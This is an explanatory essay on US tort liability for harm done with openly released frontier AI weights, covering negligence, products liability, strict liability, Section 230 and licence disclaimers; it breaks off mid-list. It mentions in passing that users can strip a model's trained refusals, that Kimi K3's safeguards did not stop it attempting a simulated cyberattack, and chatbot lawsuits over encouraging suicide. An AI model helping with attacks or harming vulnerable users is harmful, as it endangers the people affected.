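# Open-weight release and liability for harm from frontier AI

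## What is an open-weight release, and why might it let developers escape liability?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Training starts with roughly random weights and repeatedly compares the model's outputs with correct ones, adjusting the weights a little each time, until the outputs are reliably right. This process is expensive, but it produces a set of files that people can copy like any other. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can use and change such a model without its developer's oversight or control.

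An open-weight release makes less public than an open-source one. With open-source software, anyone can see the code and rebuild the program from it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. They can still repurpose it, and that is what matters for liability when a model helps to cause harm.

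### What the developer can still do after release

The most capable current AI models, called frontier models, are mostly closed, meaning that outsiders use them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this arrangement lets the developer watch for suspicious queries and attempts to trick the model past its safeguards, ask users to prove their age or profession, and cut off anyone who abuses the service. The developer can also let customers adapt the model by further training, because the adapted copy stays on the developer's machines. Ramakrishnan calls these protections decidedly imperfect but still substantial.

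Some releases fall between closed and open, giving some people more access than others, or earlier access. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. More recently, Anthropic gave a powerful model to those responsible for critical infrastructure, among others, before releasing it more widely. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by July 27. Staged release allows time for testing and for defenders to fix weak points. But if the developer eventually publishes the weights, it ends up with no more control than if it had published them on the first day.

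| What the developer can do | Closed release | Staged release, while the weights are private | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, with fewer users to watch | No |
| Refuse a request or a user | Yes | Yes, and it can choose its users in advance | Only through refusals trained into the model, which users can remove |
| Patch a flaw | Yes, for all users at once | Yes | Only by publishing a new version, while old copies stay in use |
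| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that might encourage a vulnerable person toward suicide. Any developer can test for this behaviour before release and train the model against it. After release, a closed developer can keep testing, correct the model when new failures appear, and direct users in distress toward help, but a developer that has published the weights can rely only on the work it did beforehand. Nobody in this example intends harm, so the loss of control matters for malfunctions as well as for misuse.

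Users like open models partly because the developer loses this control. They can run a model without sending data to the company that made it, and no provider can alter or discontinue their copy. Outside researchers can also inspect the weights directly, which much research on how models work requires. A developer that keeps its weights private can also lose control of its model if someone steals them.

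### How close open models are to the frontier

Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so their legal treatment matters even for the most serious harms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the average lag was four months. Epoch measures capability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better, allowing for statistical error. The lag is the time between those two dates. It grew to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. On average, the best open-weight model scored 8 index points below the leading model, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

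Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the cyberattack skills of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released 4 months earlier. On a simulated 32-step network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched closed models released just under 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been 6 to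 10 months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and warns against applying any of these findings to other capabilities.

It is not clear that the gap kept narrowing. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but reached only step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) later estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open model on cyber tasks and 6 to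 7 months behind the closed frontier.

Most of the strongest open models come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, which TechInformed reported lets anyone modify and distribute the model, with extra terms for some large businesses. American companies also publish weights, including OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google, which released Gemma 4 in April 2026, but both keep their most capable models closed. An American liability rule therefore directly affects only some of the leading developers of open models.

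### Tort law and what it is supposed to deter

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wronged them and recover money, called damages. It applies without any special statute, so it is the default law for a new technology. Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main way frontier AI is governed in the United States for as long as regulation that applies before harm occurs remains weak.

The most general tort claim is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four things. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is harmed as a result.

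- Duty: the developer owed a legal obligation of care to people such as this patient, whom it has never dealt with.
- Breach: the developer fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done, for instance by skipping tests that would have revealed the danger.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without that failure, and the link between the two is close enough for the law to count. Lawyers call the closeness requirement proximate cause, and a criminal who steps in between can make it hard to meet.
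- Damage: the patient suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. Bodily injury qualifies. Purely financial loss often does not.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm without having been careless. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite, for example, commonly pays for the damage however careful they were, because the activity is so dangerous. Products liability is a separate set of rules for defective products that businesses sell or distribute commercially. A product may be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because the whole design is unreasonably unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. There is disagreement about how well these rules fit a file that a company gives away, and Ramakrishnan says open-source release is one of the areas that products liability struggles to cover. He favours negligence as the main basis for AI cases, partly because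 it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others.

Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them should also make people more careful. Suppose a $1 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 2% to 1%. The measure would prevent $2 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the accident would harm only strangers and the developer owed them nothing, the developer would be spending its own money to protect other people. Either strict liability or negligence would give it a reason to buy the measure. Under strict liability, the measure would reduce the damages it expects to pay from $4 million to $2 million, which is more than the measure costs. Under negligence, a court could find the developer careless for skipping such a cheap precaution, while a developer that took it could expect to owe nothing.

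This calculation assumes that the defendant can pay the damages. Someone with $20 million in total cannot lose more than that, so the same measure saves them only 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, and they will not spend $1 million on it. Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" when their reachable assets are too small to cover a judgment. Deterrence also weakens when victims cannot find out who hurt them or cannot prove how.

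Liability can also discourage some useful behaviour. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their models, since what they learn could become evidence against them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma similarly argue in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that a company that opens its safety tests and operating logs to outsiders gives plaintiffs records they could use against it.

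### The escape claim and its rival

Open release complicates liability because it divides control among several parties. The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, describes these parties in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* (2026). One organisation trains the model and decides to publish it. A host, such as the website Hugging Face, stores and distributes the weights. Someone else may then train the model further, and another party may build it into a product and decide what data and tools it can access. He supports open weights and thinks each party should answer for the choices it controlled, but he concedes that dividing control makes it harder to say who is responsible when harm occurs.

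A worry follows from this, and it has five steps.

1. Liability makes closed deployment costlier. A closed developer is easy to identify, keeps records, and could have stepped in at any time, so a victim can argue that it should have. Early American suits over chatbots have gone after companies that run the service themselves, among them *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In *Garcia*, a case over a user's suicide, a federal court in Florida let the suit proceed in 2025.

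2. Open release carries less liability. Nobel and colleagues write that the most irreversible kind of openness "may carry the least legal risk". Open licences almost always include a disclaimer, a term by which the supplier refuses warranties and responsibility for harm. A releaser can argue that what strangers did later was too remote from its own conduct to satisfy proximate cause. It can also argue that no one could have built safeguards that users are unable to remove, so the law should not blame it for failing to. And once copies and variants have spread, a victim may be unable to trace the harm to any one party.

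3. Developers respond by opening their models. If the same capability brings a smaller legal bill when the developer gives it away, some developers that would have kept a model closed will publish it. This is a prediction about business decisions, and it requires the legal saving to outweigh the revenue and the trade secrets that a developer gives up.

4. The people who modify the models cannot be made to pay. Many are anonymous, and many have little money. Removing a model's safeguards takes only modest skill, so the group includes people whom no court would ever hear of until after the harm.

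5. Nobody who can prevent the harm has a reason to. The releaser could have tested more, or withheld the weights, but expects no bill. The modifier could hold back but has nothing to lose. The victim has the strongest interest in prevention and no control over the model.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. For example, if courts do hold releasers liable, modifiers' lack of money does not undermine deterrence, because there is still a defendant who can pay and had a chance to prevent the harm. Nobel and colleagues are cautious about the legal part, writing that developers "may find shelter" in these defences. One of the defences, the rule against recovery for purely financial loss, would often help a closed developer too, so it does little to explain why opening a model would be legally safer.

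The opposing argument is that open release increases a developer's liability, because the developer cannot monitor or recall what it has published. A closed developer that learns of a flaw can fix it and limit the damage, but an open developer remains exposed to claims over every copy in circulation. A plaintiff could also argue that it was careless to publish a dangerous model knowing it could not be corrected. Legislation can also put open developers at greater risk. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed monitoring and other duties after release. Nobel and colleagues think the developer of an open frontier model could not have met these duties, because it cannot enforce safeguards on other people's machines or update copies it no longer holds. They add that small teams and volunteer projects lack the reserves and insurance to survive a lawsuit,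 so a blunt expansion of liability could drive them out and leave the field to large firms.

Both claims start from the fact that a developer cannot take back a model once it has released the weights. If the escape claim is right, this inability is a defence against liability, so stronger liability would push developers toward open release. If the rival claim is right, the developer is at fault for giving up control of the model, and stronger liability would keep more models closed.

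## Can a developer be sued for harm done with weights it released?

A victim can sue a developer for harm done with weights it released, and negligence is the most promising claim. No American court appears to have ruled on such a case, so a judge would have to reason from older decisions on other subjects, such as anthrax, car sales and ships' valves.

Suppose the model used in the hospital attack was good at finding software flaws, and the attacker trained it further so that it stopped refusing harmful requests. Suppose also that the patient died because her doctors could not see her records. The police never identify the attacker, so her family sues the company that published the weights.

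The family has a stronger claim because the harm was physical. If the attacker had only stolen money from a bank's customers, those customers might have had no claim against the company, however careless it had been.

### The duty of care

The family must first persuade a judge that the company owed the patient a duty of care. American judges often take their rules from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and they can owe it to strangers. Ramakrishnan reads this rule as covering people who enable someone else's crime. On that reading, the company owed a duty to anyone an attacker might foreseeably hurt with its model.

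Courts make exceptions for policy reasons, often to protect ordinary commerce. For example, they have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences. In its commentary, the Institute groups car sales with gun sales and roadside advertising. Some buyers will foreseeably misuse what they buy, and some drivers will look at the advertisement instead of the road, but these businesses are socially accepted. A judge should therefore consider the wider effects of liability before letting a jury hear the case. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court relied on such effects when it held that employers had no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families.

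The company would argue that publishing weights is ordinary commerce too, because most people who download a model use it lawfully and the company cannot screen them. If the judge agreed, the case would end before anyone examined how carefully the company had tested the model, and other developers could cite the ruling.

The family's best precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after someone mailed anthrax. His widow sued the federal government, claiming the anthrax came from an army laboratory with poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse, even when a third party does the killing. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often refuse to make a policy exception when a criminal has taken a dangerous thing from the defendant, at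 least if the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

A laboratory tries to keep its anthrax locked up, whereas the company gave its weights to everyone. The family would say this strengthens its case, because someone who must guard a dangerous thing against thieves can hardly be free to hand it out. The company would answer that anthrax has almost no use outside a laboratory, while its model helps many people write software and could have helped the hospital fix its own flaws. The anthrax comparison would therefore work best against a model with a catastrophic ability that few people need for anything lawful. For a general coding assistant, a judge might find the car dealer a closer match. Ramakrishnan leaves open how much liability developers should face for foreseeable misuse.

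### The attacker's crime and the modified weights

Even if the company owed a duty, it could argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. Section 449 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* limits this argument. If the likelihood of a crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless, the crime does not relieve the defendant of liability. For example, a hotel that ignores a broken lock on a guest's door cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made ignoring the lock careless.

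The family would therefore argue that publishing the model was careless precisely because criminals could use it to attack computers. If the company's own tests had shown the model was good at such attacks, those tests would help prove that the company could foresee what happened. But section 449 only stops the company from using the criminals' acts as an excuse. The family would still have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which depends on what precautions it could have taken before release.

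Hosts and cloud companies can also argue that misuse is too remote from what they did. *Unbundling AI Openness*, an earlier draft of an article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), suggests that this argument is weaker for a cloud company that runs open models, because the company can often monitor how customers use its machines and intervene.

The attacker also changed the model before using it. The company could argue that the model it published would have refused to help, and that the attacker built a different one. But developers know how easily users can remove safeguards, so this change was foreseeable. Nobel and colleagues think a court could even find it careless to release a model the developer knew it could not control or recall.

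The company's best authority here is *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). After a sailor died of a cancer caused by asbestos, his family sued the makers of valves and pumps used on Navy warships. The asbestos was in insulation and replacement parts that other manufacturers had supplied and the Navy had used with the valves and pumps. The California Supreme Court rejected both strict liability and negligence claims, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknown hazards in every product that someone might use with theirs. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably stronger for general-purpose AI models, since people can adapt them in more ways than any developer could foresee.

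*O'Neil* protects a manufacturer when the danger comes from someone else's product, but the court left room for liability where the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm. The patient's family could argue that the attacker only removed the model's refusals, and that its hacking skill was already in the weights the company had published.

It would be harder to blame the developer if the danger came from someone else's modification. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights from the developer and trains the model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable if the university did this carelessly and the model misdiagnosed a patient, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. A court that followed this reasoning would need evidence of what the model could do before and after the modification.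 That evidence may not exist if nobody finds the modified copy.

### Proving that the model made a difference

The family must also show that the patient would have lived if the company had acted with care, and open release makes this harder to prove. A developer that runs its own model can keep logs of the attacker's requests. A downloaded copy sends nothing back to the developer, so Ramakrishnan expects victims of a cyberattack to have more trouble proving which model the attacker used. The company could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a different open model or with ordinary hacking tools.

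The family must also show that the company's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the death, which lawyers call tortious-aspect causation. If the company skipped a safety test, for example, the family would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have changed or withheld the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that this requirement will often defeat deserving plaintiffs, because nobody can trace a model's behaviour through its inner workings to the missing test. Causation is easier to show if the careless act was publishing the weights at all, since the attacker would otherwise have had no copy.

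Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital mistakenly told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could be sure that the extra dose caused the disease. The court held that when an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a missing sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court required the defendant to pay in full, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

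These decisions would help a family with strong evidence of carelessness, but in both cases the plaintiffs knew whose conduct they were complaining about. Courts have occasionally helped plaintiffs who could not identify who had harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff could not tell which company had made the DES, a synthetic hormone, that her mother had taken during pregnancy. The California Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This approach would probably work poorly for open models. The makers of DES sold essentially the same drug, while models differ in what they can do, and developers that give them away have no sales from which to calculate a share.

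### Products liability for free models

The family might prefer to claim that the model was a defective product. Under a standard California jury instruction, a plaintiff who shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm will win unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the family would bear the burden of proof.

Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let her negligence and products liability claims go ahead, holding that the chatbot was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The defendants agreed to settle this and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury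 reached a verdict.

*Garcia* helps victims, but it does not bind other courts, and it concerned an app that the company ran as a business. Rulings on other software conflict. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product. A California trial judge held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them proceed.

Even if the court accepts that a model is a product, the family must still show that publishing free weights was a commercial distribution. A developer that charges nothing can still be a commercial distributor. Under section 20(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the term includes those who provide products to others to promote the products' use or "some other commercial activity".

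Ramakrishnan therefore distinguishes between developers that publish weights for commercial advantage and those that publish them for other reasons. A company might give away a model because it sells something people will want to use with it, a strategy known as commoditising the complement. He thinks products liability arguably, but not clearly, applies to such a release. He thinks it almost certainly does not apply if the developer has no commercial motive. Under this test, a products liability claim would be much easier to win against a company that publishes weights and sells paid hosting for the same model than against a university laboratory publishing its research.

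The test makes the victim's claim depend on the developer's motives, which don't affect how dangerous the model is. Courts could avoid this by applying products liability to every release, but Ramakrishnan points out that everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. A hobbyist who downloaded a defective model and built it into a free app might then be liable alongside the developer. Courts could make an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

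The family would also have to identify a defect. California juries consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible, and researchers have not yet found safeguards for open weights that users cannot remove. The family might reply that a closed model was the safer alternative, but a closed model would have the same design and differ only in how it was distributed. A failure to test is also hard to treat as a design defect. Ramakrishnan observes that nobody designs a model's weights in the usual sense, so asking a jury about alternative designs may only obscure the question of how much testing the developer should have done. Negligence lets the jury consider that question directly, and it applies regardless of the developer's motives.

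### Free supply and charitable immunity

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that ordinary tort law gives no basis for the common assumption that anyone who gives software away is safe from lawsuits. Choi traces this supposed exemption to charitable immunity, a doctrine that courts have largely abandoned, and thinks that openness should not decide liability at all. Critics of "open" models have mostly argued about whether the models deserve that label, as if a truly open one would be immune.

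Charitable immunity, which American courts began to adopt in the nineteenth century, barred people from recovering damages from a charity that had carelessly injured them. In *McDonald v. Massachusetts General Hospital* (1876), a patient sued over the treatment of his broken leg, and the court protected the hospital partly because donors had given their money to care for the sick. Later judges saw less reason to leave injured people uncompensated for the sake of charity, especially once charities could buy insurance. A federal appeals court rejected the rule in *Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), and most states have since abolished or limited it. The rule protected only charities, whereas many developers that release powerful models are businesses.

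Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, had already made a similar argument about donated software, comparing it to donated food and blood. When judges decided food and blood cases without a statute, the fact that the product was a gift made no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors partial protection. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. Donors would not have needed this protection if they had already been immune.

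The argument goes against a strong consensus. Choi cites a 2024 review of the scholarship on software liability in which no article supported making open-source developers liable. The case for leniency is easiest to see with someone like Lasse Collin. For years he maintained the compression tool XZ Utils alone, as an unpaid hobby, although it was installed on hundreds of millions of computers. People using false names pressed him to share control, and in 2024 one of them hid a back door in the code. Another volunteer noticed it before it spread widely. A company that spends heavily to train a frontier model has a weaker case for leniency, since it can afford to test what it releases.

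Under Choi's argument, releasers get no automatic exemption, but the family would still have to prove every part of its negligence claim. A judge could also effectively exempt releasers by ruling that they owe no duty of care, on the ground that liability would deprive the public of useful models. Choi would resist this because he holds that the public benefits of a donation do not outweigh the usual reasons for requiring care. Ramakrishnan is more willing to let such benefits narrow a developer's duty in some kinds of cases.

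### Section 230

Tort law does not give immunity to a developer that releases weights, but the developer might seek it under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. That section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people usually cannot sue a social network over what its users post.

This defence suits a host better than a developer that releases its own model. If a stranger uploads a modified model to a website, the site's operator can say that the stranger provided the weights. Nobel and colleagues expect hosts and cloud companies to raise section 230, but note that courts have yet to decide whether it would work. The developer in the hospital case made the weights it published, so they were not someone else's information. It might claim that the attacker was responsible for whatever the modified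 model later wrote. But under section 230, a person partly responsible for creating information also counts as one of its providers, and the model's abilities came from the developer's training. The family could add that it was suing over a careless decision to release the model, regardless of who wrote the harmful code.

These predictions are based on the statute's wording, and a court could read it differently. Free-speech defences, which publishers of gun files have tested in court, do not depend on section 230.

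### Negligence or strict liability

Because negligence is hard to prove, some scholars would make developers strictly liable for at least some of the harm their models cause. Weil is a leading advocate. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host introduces him as arguing that liability law may be the best tool for shaping AI developers' decisions. Under strict liability, the patient's family would not have to show which test the company should have run. The company would also have to count the full expected cost of attacks when deciding whether to release the weights.

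Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make a developer pay for all the harm its model causes while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $10 million, bring everyone else $100 million in benefits and cause $40 million in expected harm. Society would be $70 million better off if the model were published. But under strict liability the developer would expect to pay $40 million to earn $10 million, so it would keep the weights private. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable, and the developer would then owe nothing. If the benefit to everyone else were only $20 million, the expected harm would exceed the total benefit of $30 million, and a court should find the release careless.

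The objection matters particularly for open weights, because a developer that gives its model away collects little of what the model is worth to others. But under negligence, the victims in this example bear the whole $40 million themselves if the release is reasonable. Judges and juries would also have to estimate all these benefits and harms, probably years after the release and with little data.

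One reply from defenders of strict liability is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close, as an English judge wrote in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven useful products off the market, including vaccines. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* observes that American law limits liability for many new technologies, among them COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. That pattern is suggestive but does not show that these technologies would have failed without those limits.

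The other reply is that governments should reward the benefits directly. Weil proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for useful kinds of AI development, and the economist Steven Shavell has argued more generally for combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses. Even a generous subsidy might not change how developers treat particular abilities. A developer liable for every misuse of a piece of code would still train its model to refuse to write that code, however much general funding the developer received.

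A more limited proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts already impose strict liability on people who carry out some abnormally dangerous activities, but they have generally refused to extend it to those who sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must lie in the activity itself and not in someone's improper use of a product. A developer that releases weights looks more like a gun seller than like someone blasting rock. The *Restatement (Third)* also says that an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, so the argument for strict liability will weaken as more developers release capable models.

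A legislature could override these rules, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would struggle to say which abilities count. A model that can carry out a whole cyberattack seems to qualify, but it is unclear whether one that only finds flaws in complicated code should. Defenders also need to find those flaws, and once attackers have many capable models to choose from, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

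His most important argument about open-weight models is that strict liability could do more than negligence to push developers toward open release. Victims have more trouble tracing harm to downloaded weights, so under either rule a developer can reduce the damages it expects to pay by releasing weights, even though this is riskier. A court applying negligence can hold that choice against a developer that had no good reason for it, whereas the choice adds nothing to what the developer owes under strict liability. Negligence would only restrain developers, however, if some victims could gather enough evidence to sue.

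Ramakrishnan wants to make negligence easier to prove in one situation, when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. He would let the jury infer from the model's behaviour alone that the developer was careless. This would do little for the patient's family, because the modified model did what the attacker wanted.

### Liability for applications only

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, would go further in protecting developers. He argued in June 2024 that liability should attach to applications built to meet particular customers' needs, not to the underlying models. According to Ramakrishnan, the view that developers should bear no liability for misuse is indefensible both as a reading of current law and as policy.

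Others make milder versions of Ng's argument. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, warns in a brief on open models that liability for downstream harm would probably fall hardest on open developers, and suggests that some measures would work better further down the supply chain. Nobel and colleagues also see advantages in focusing on businesses that use open models commercially. Courts could expect these businesses to investigate a model in proportion to the risk. A company selling a medical tool, for example, would have to read the model's documentation and check for known flaws.

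This approach works when there is a business between the developer and the victim. If a company had built a careless diagnostic tool from the open model, the patient's family could sue that company, which chose the use and earned money from it. In the hospital attack, only the attacker built an application. Under Ng's rule, the family would have a claim against the attacker, whom the police could not find, but not against the developer that published the weights.

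## Do licence terms protect the developer that releases a model?

Even if lawmakers do not adopt a rule like Ng's, developers can try to limit their liability through the licence, the document that sets out what others may do with a model and on what terms. A licence can protect a developer from many claims by businesses that build on its model and from some claims by users. It offers little protection against claims by strangers, such as the patient in the hospital attack, because they never agreed to its terms.

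### What the licences contain

Many developers publish weights under licences originally written for software, such as the MIT licence and Apache 2.0. Both let people use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose. Other developers write their own licences with more conditions, as Meta did for its Llama models.

The developer supplies the model "as is" under the disclaimers in these licences, with no promises about quality. A use restriction forbids certain uses, often through a separate acceptable use policy. An indemnity is the user's promise to cover the developer's losses if someone else sues the developer.

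| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Meta's Llama licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises about quality | None | None, unless the law requires them or the developer agrees in writing | None, for the model or its outputs |
| Liability the developer refuses | All, in contract, tort or otherwise | All damages, including for negligence, except where the law forbids this | Lost profits and indirect or consequential losses |
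| Forbidden uses | None | None | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy, such as breaking the law or deceiving people |
| Indemnity | None | Only from people who add their own warranty or accept extra liability when they redistribute | From every user |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. The indemnity in the Llama licence covers any third-party claim "arising out of or related to your use or distribution" of the model, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. According to the site's summary, *Llama Community License Agreement*, Meta may also end the licence if a user breaches any term.

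Most popular open models come with far fewer conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 307 had permissive licences, which allow almost any use; 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy. This count excludes Alibaba's policy for the 96 Qwen models in the sample, because neither their licences nor their documentation mentions it. Seventy-five models had no explicit licence, so their developers may have had no disclaimer to rely on.

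The researchers also studied model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. Almost every model had one, and the researchers counted safety information in 376. That number may be too high, because they searched for keywords such as "capabilities", which a card could easily contain without discussing any danger. Many cards warned in general terms that a model might produce harmful content but didn't explain how anyone had tested it. More popular models did not have better documentation.

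This sample reflects popularity, so it includes small and old models. But several leading developers use the same licences. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in 2025, and Alibaba mostly uses Apache 2.0 for Qwen. Kimi K3 is an exception. Moonshot released it under its own licence, which has extra terms for some large businesses.

### Why disclaimers have worked for software

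Choi argues that open-source software has stayed out of tort law in large part because of its licence terms. The programmers who wrote the early free-software licences wanted to say explicitly that people who pay nothing should not expect a guarantee. Today essentially all software licences contain a disclaimer, and many programmers attach the MIT licence to their work without much thought.

American courts have mostly enforced these terms. Since the mid-1990s they have tended to treat faulty software as a matter for contract law, especially when the customer lost money and nobody was hurt. Because the contracts disclaimed nearly everything, customers had little or no remedy. However, Choi notes that courts have sometimes strained to find ways around disclaimers, and that some have allowed tort claims over data breaches that caused only financial loss.

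This history is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI model injured someone. The typical plaintiff in a software case had a contract with the supplier and had lost money. Physical injury has long been an exception to the courts' preference for contract law, and many victims of AI would have no contract with the developer.

### A stranger hurt by someone else's use

Suppose a developer publishes a model without testing whether it gives safe advice about household repairs. A tenant downloads it and asks how to wire an electric heater. The model gives dangerously wrong instructions, the tenant follows them, and the resulting fire burns the tenant and a neighbour.

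The neighbour can sue the developer as if the licence did not exist. A contract ordinarily cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it, and the neighbour never downloaded the model. The neighbour would still have to prove a duty of care, carelessness and causation. But the developer could not defeat the claim merely because the model was free, since, as Choi argues, the supposed immunity for open-source AI rests on a discredited theory about charities.

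The same is true of the patient in the hospital attack. The worst harms people fear from open models, such as attacks on infrastructure or engineered diseases, would mostly hurt strangers, so disclaimers offer the least protection where potential damages are largest.

Even people who use a model may not be party to its licence. If the tenant had used a home-repair app, the app's terms would have applied, and the tenant might never have known which model the app ran on. The app company could write its terms to protect its suppliers too, including the model's developer, but the developer would then depend on a contract it did not write.

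### A user hurt by the model

The tenant who downloaded the model has a weaker position than the neighbour, but the developer must first show that the tenant agreed to the disclaimer. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce licence terms against people who had downloaded a free program by clicking a button. The terms were further down the page, where users could easily miss them. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew or should have known about them.

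For many open models, a user can download the weights with a single line of code and never open the licence. Meta has a stronger argument that users agreed to its terms, because people who request Llama through its official channels must actively accept the licence. But a person who gets a copy from a friend skips that step.

Chae and colleagues describe an open-source licence as a one-sided grant of permission, which takes effect without anyone agreeing to it. That makes the licence easy to use, but it weakens the argument that the tenant gave up a right to sue. A disclaimer could still serve as a warning. If the tenant had read that the model's advice was unreliable and followed it anyway, a jury might reduce the damages because the tenant was careless too.

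If the tenant did agree, the law limits what the agreement can achieve. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was hurt when the steering failed on a car her husband had bought. The printed contract limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts, but the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let this defeat her claim. Later rules reflect the same hostility to disclaimers of bodily injury:

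- Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, presumes that it is unconscionable to limit damages for personal injury from consumer goods. A free download may not count as a sale of goods, so the tenant might have to persuade a court to apply the rule by analogy.
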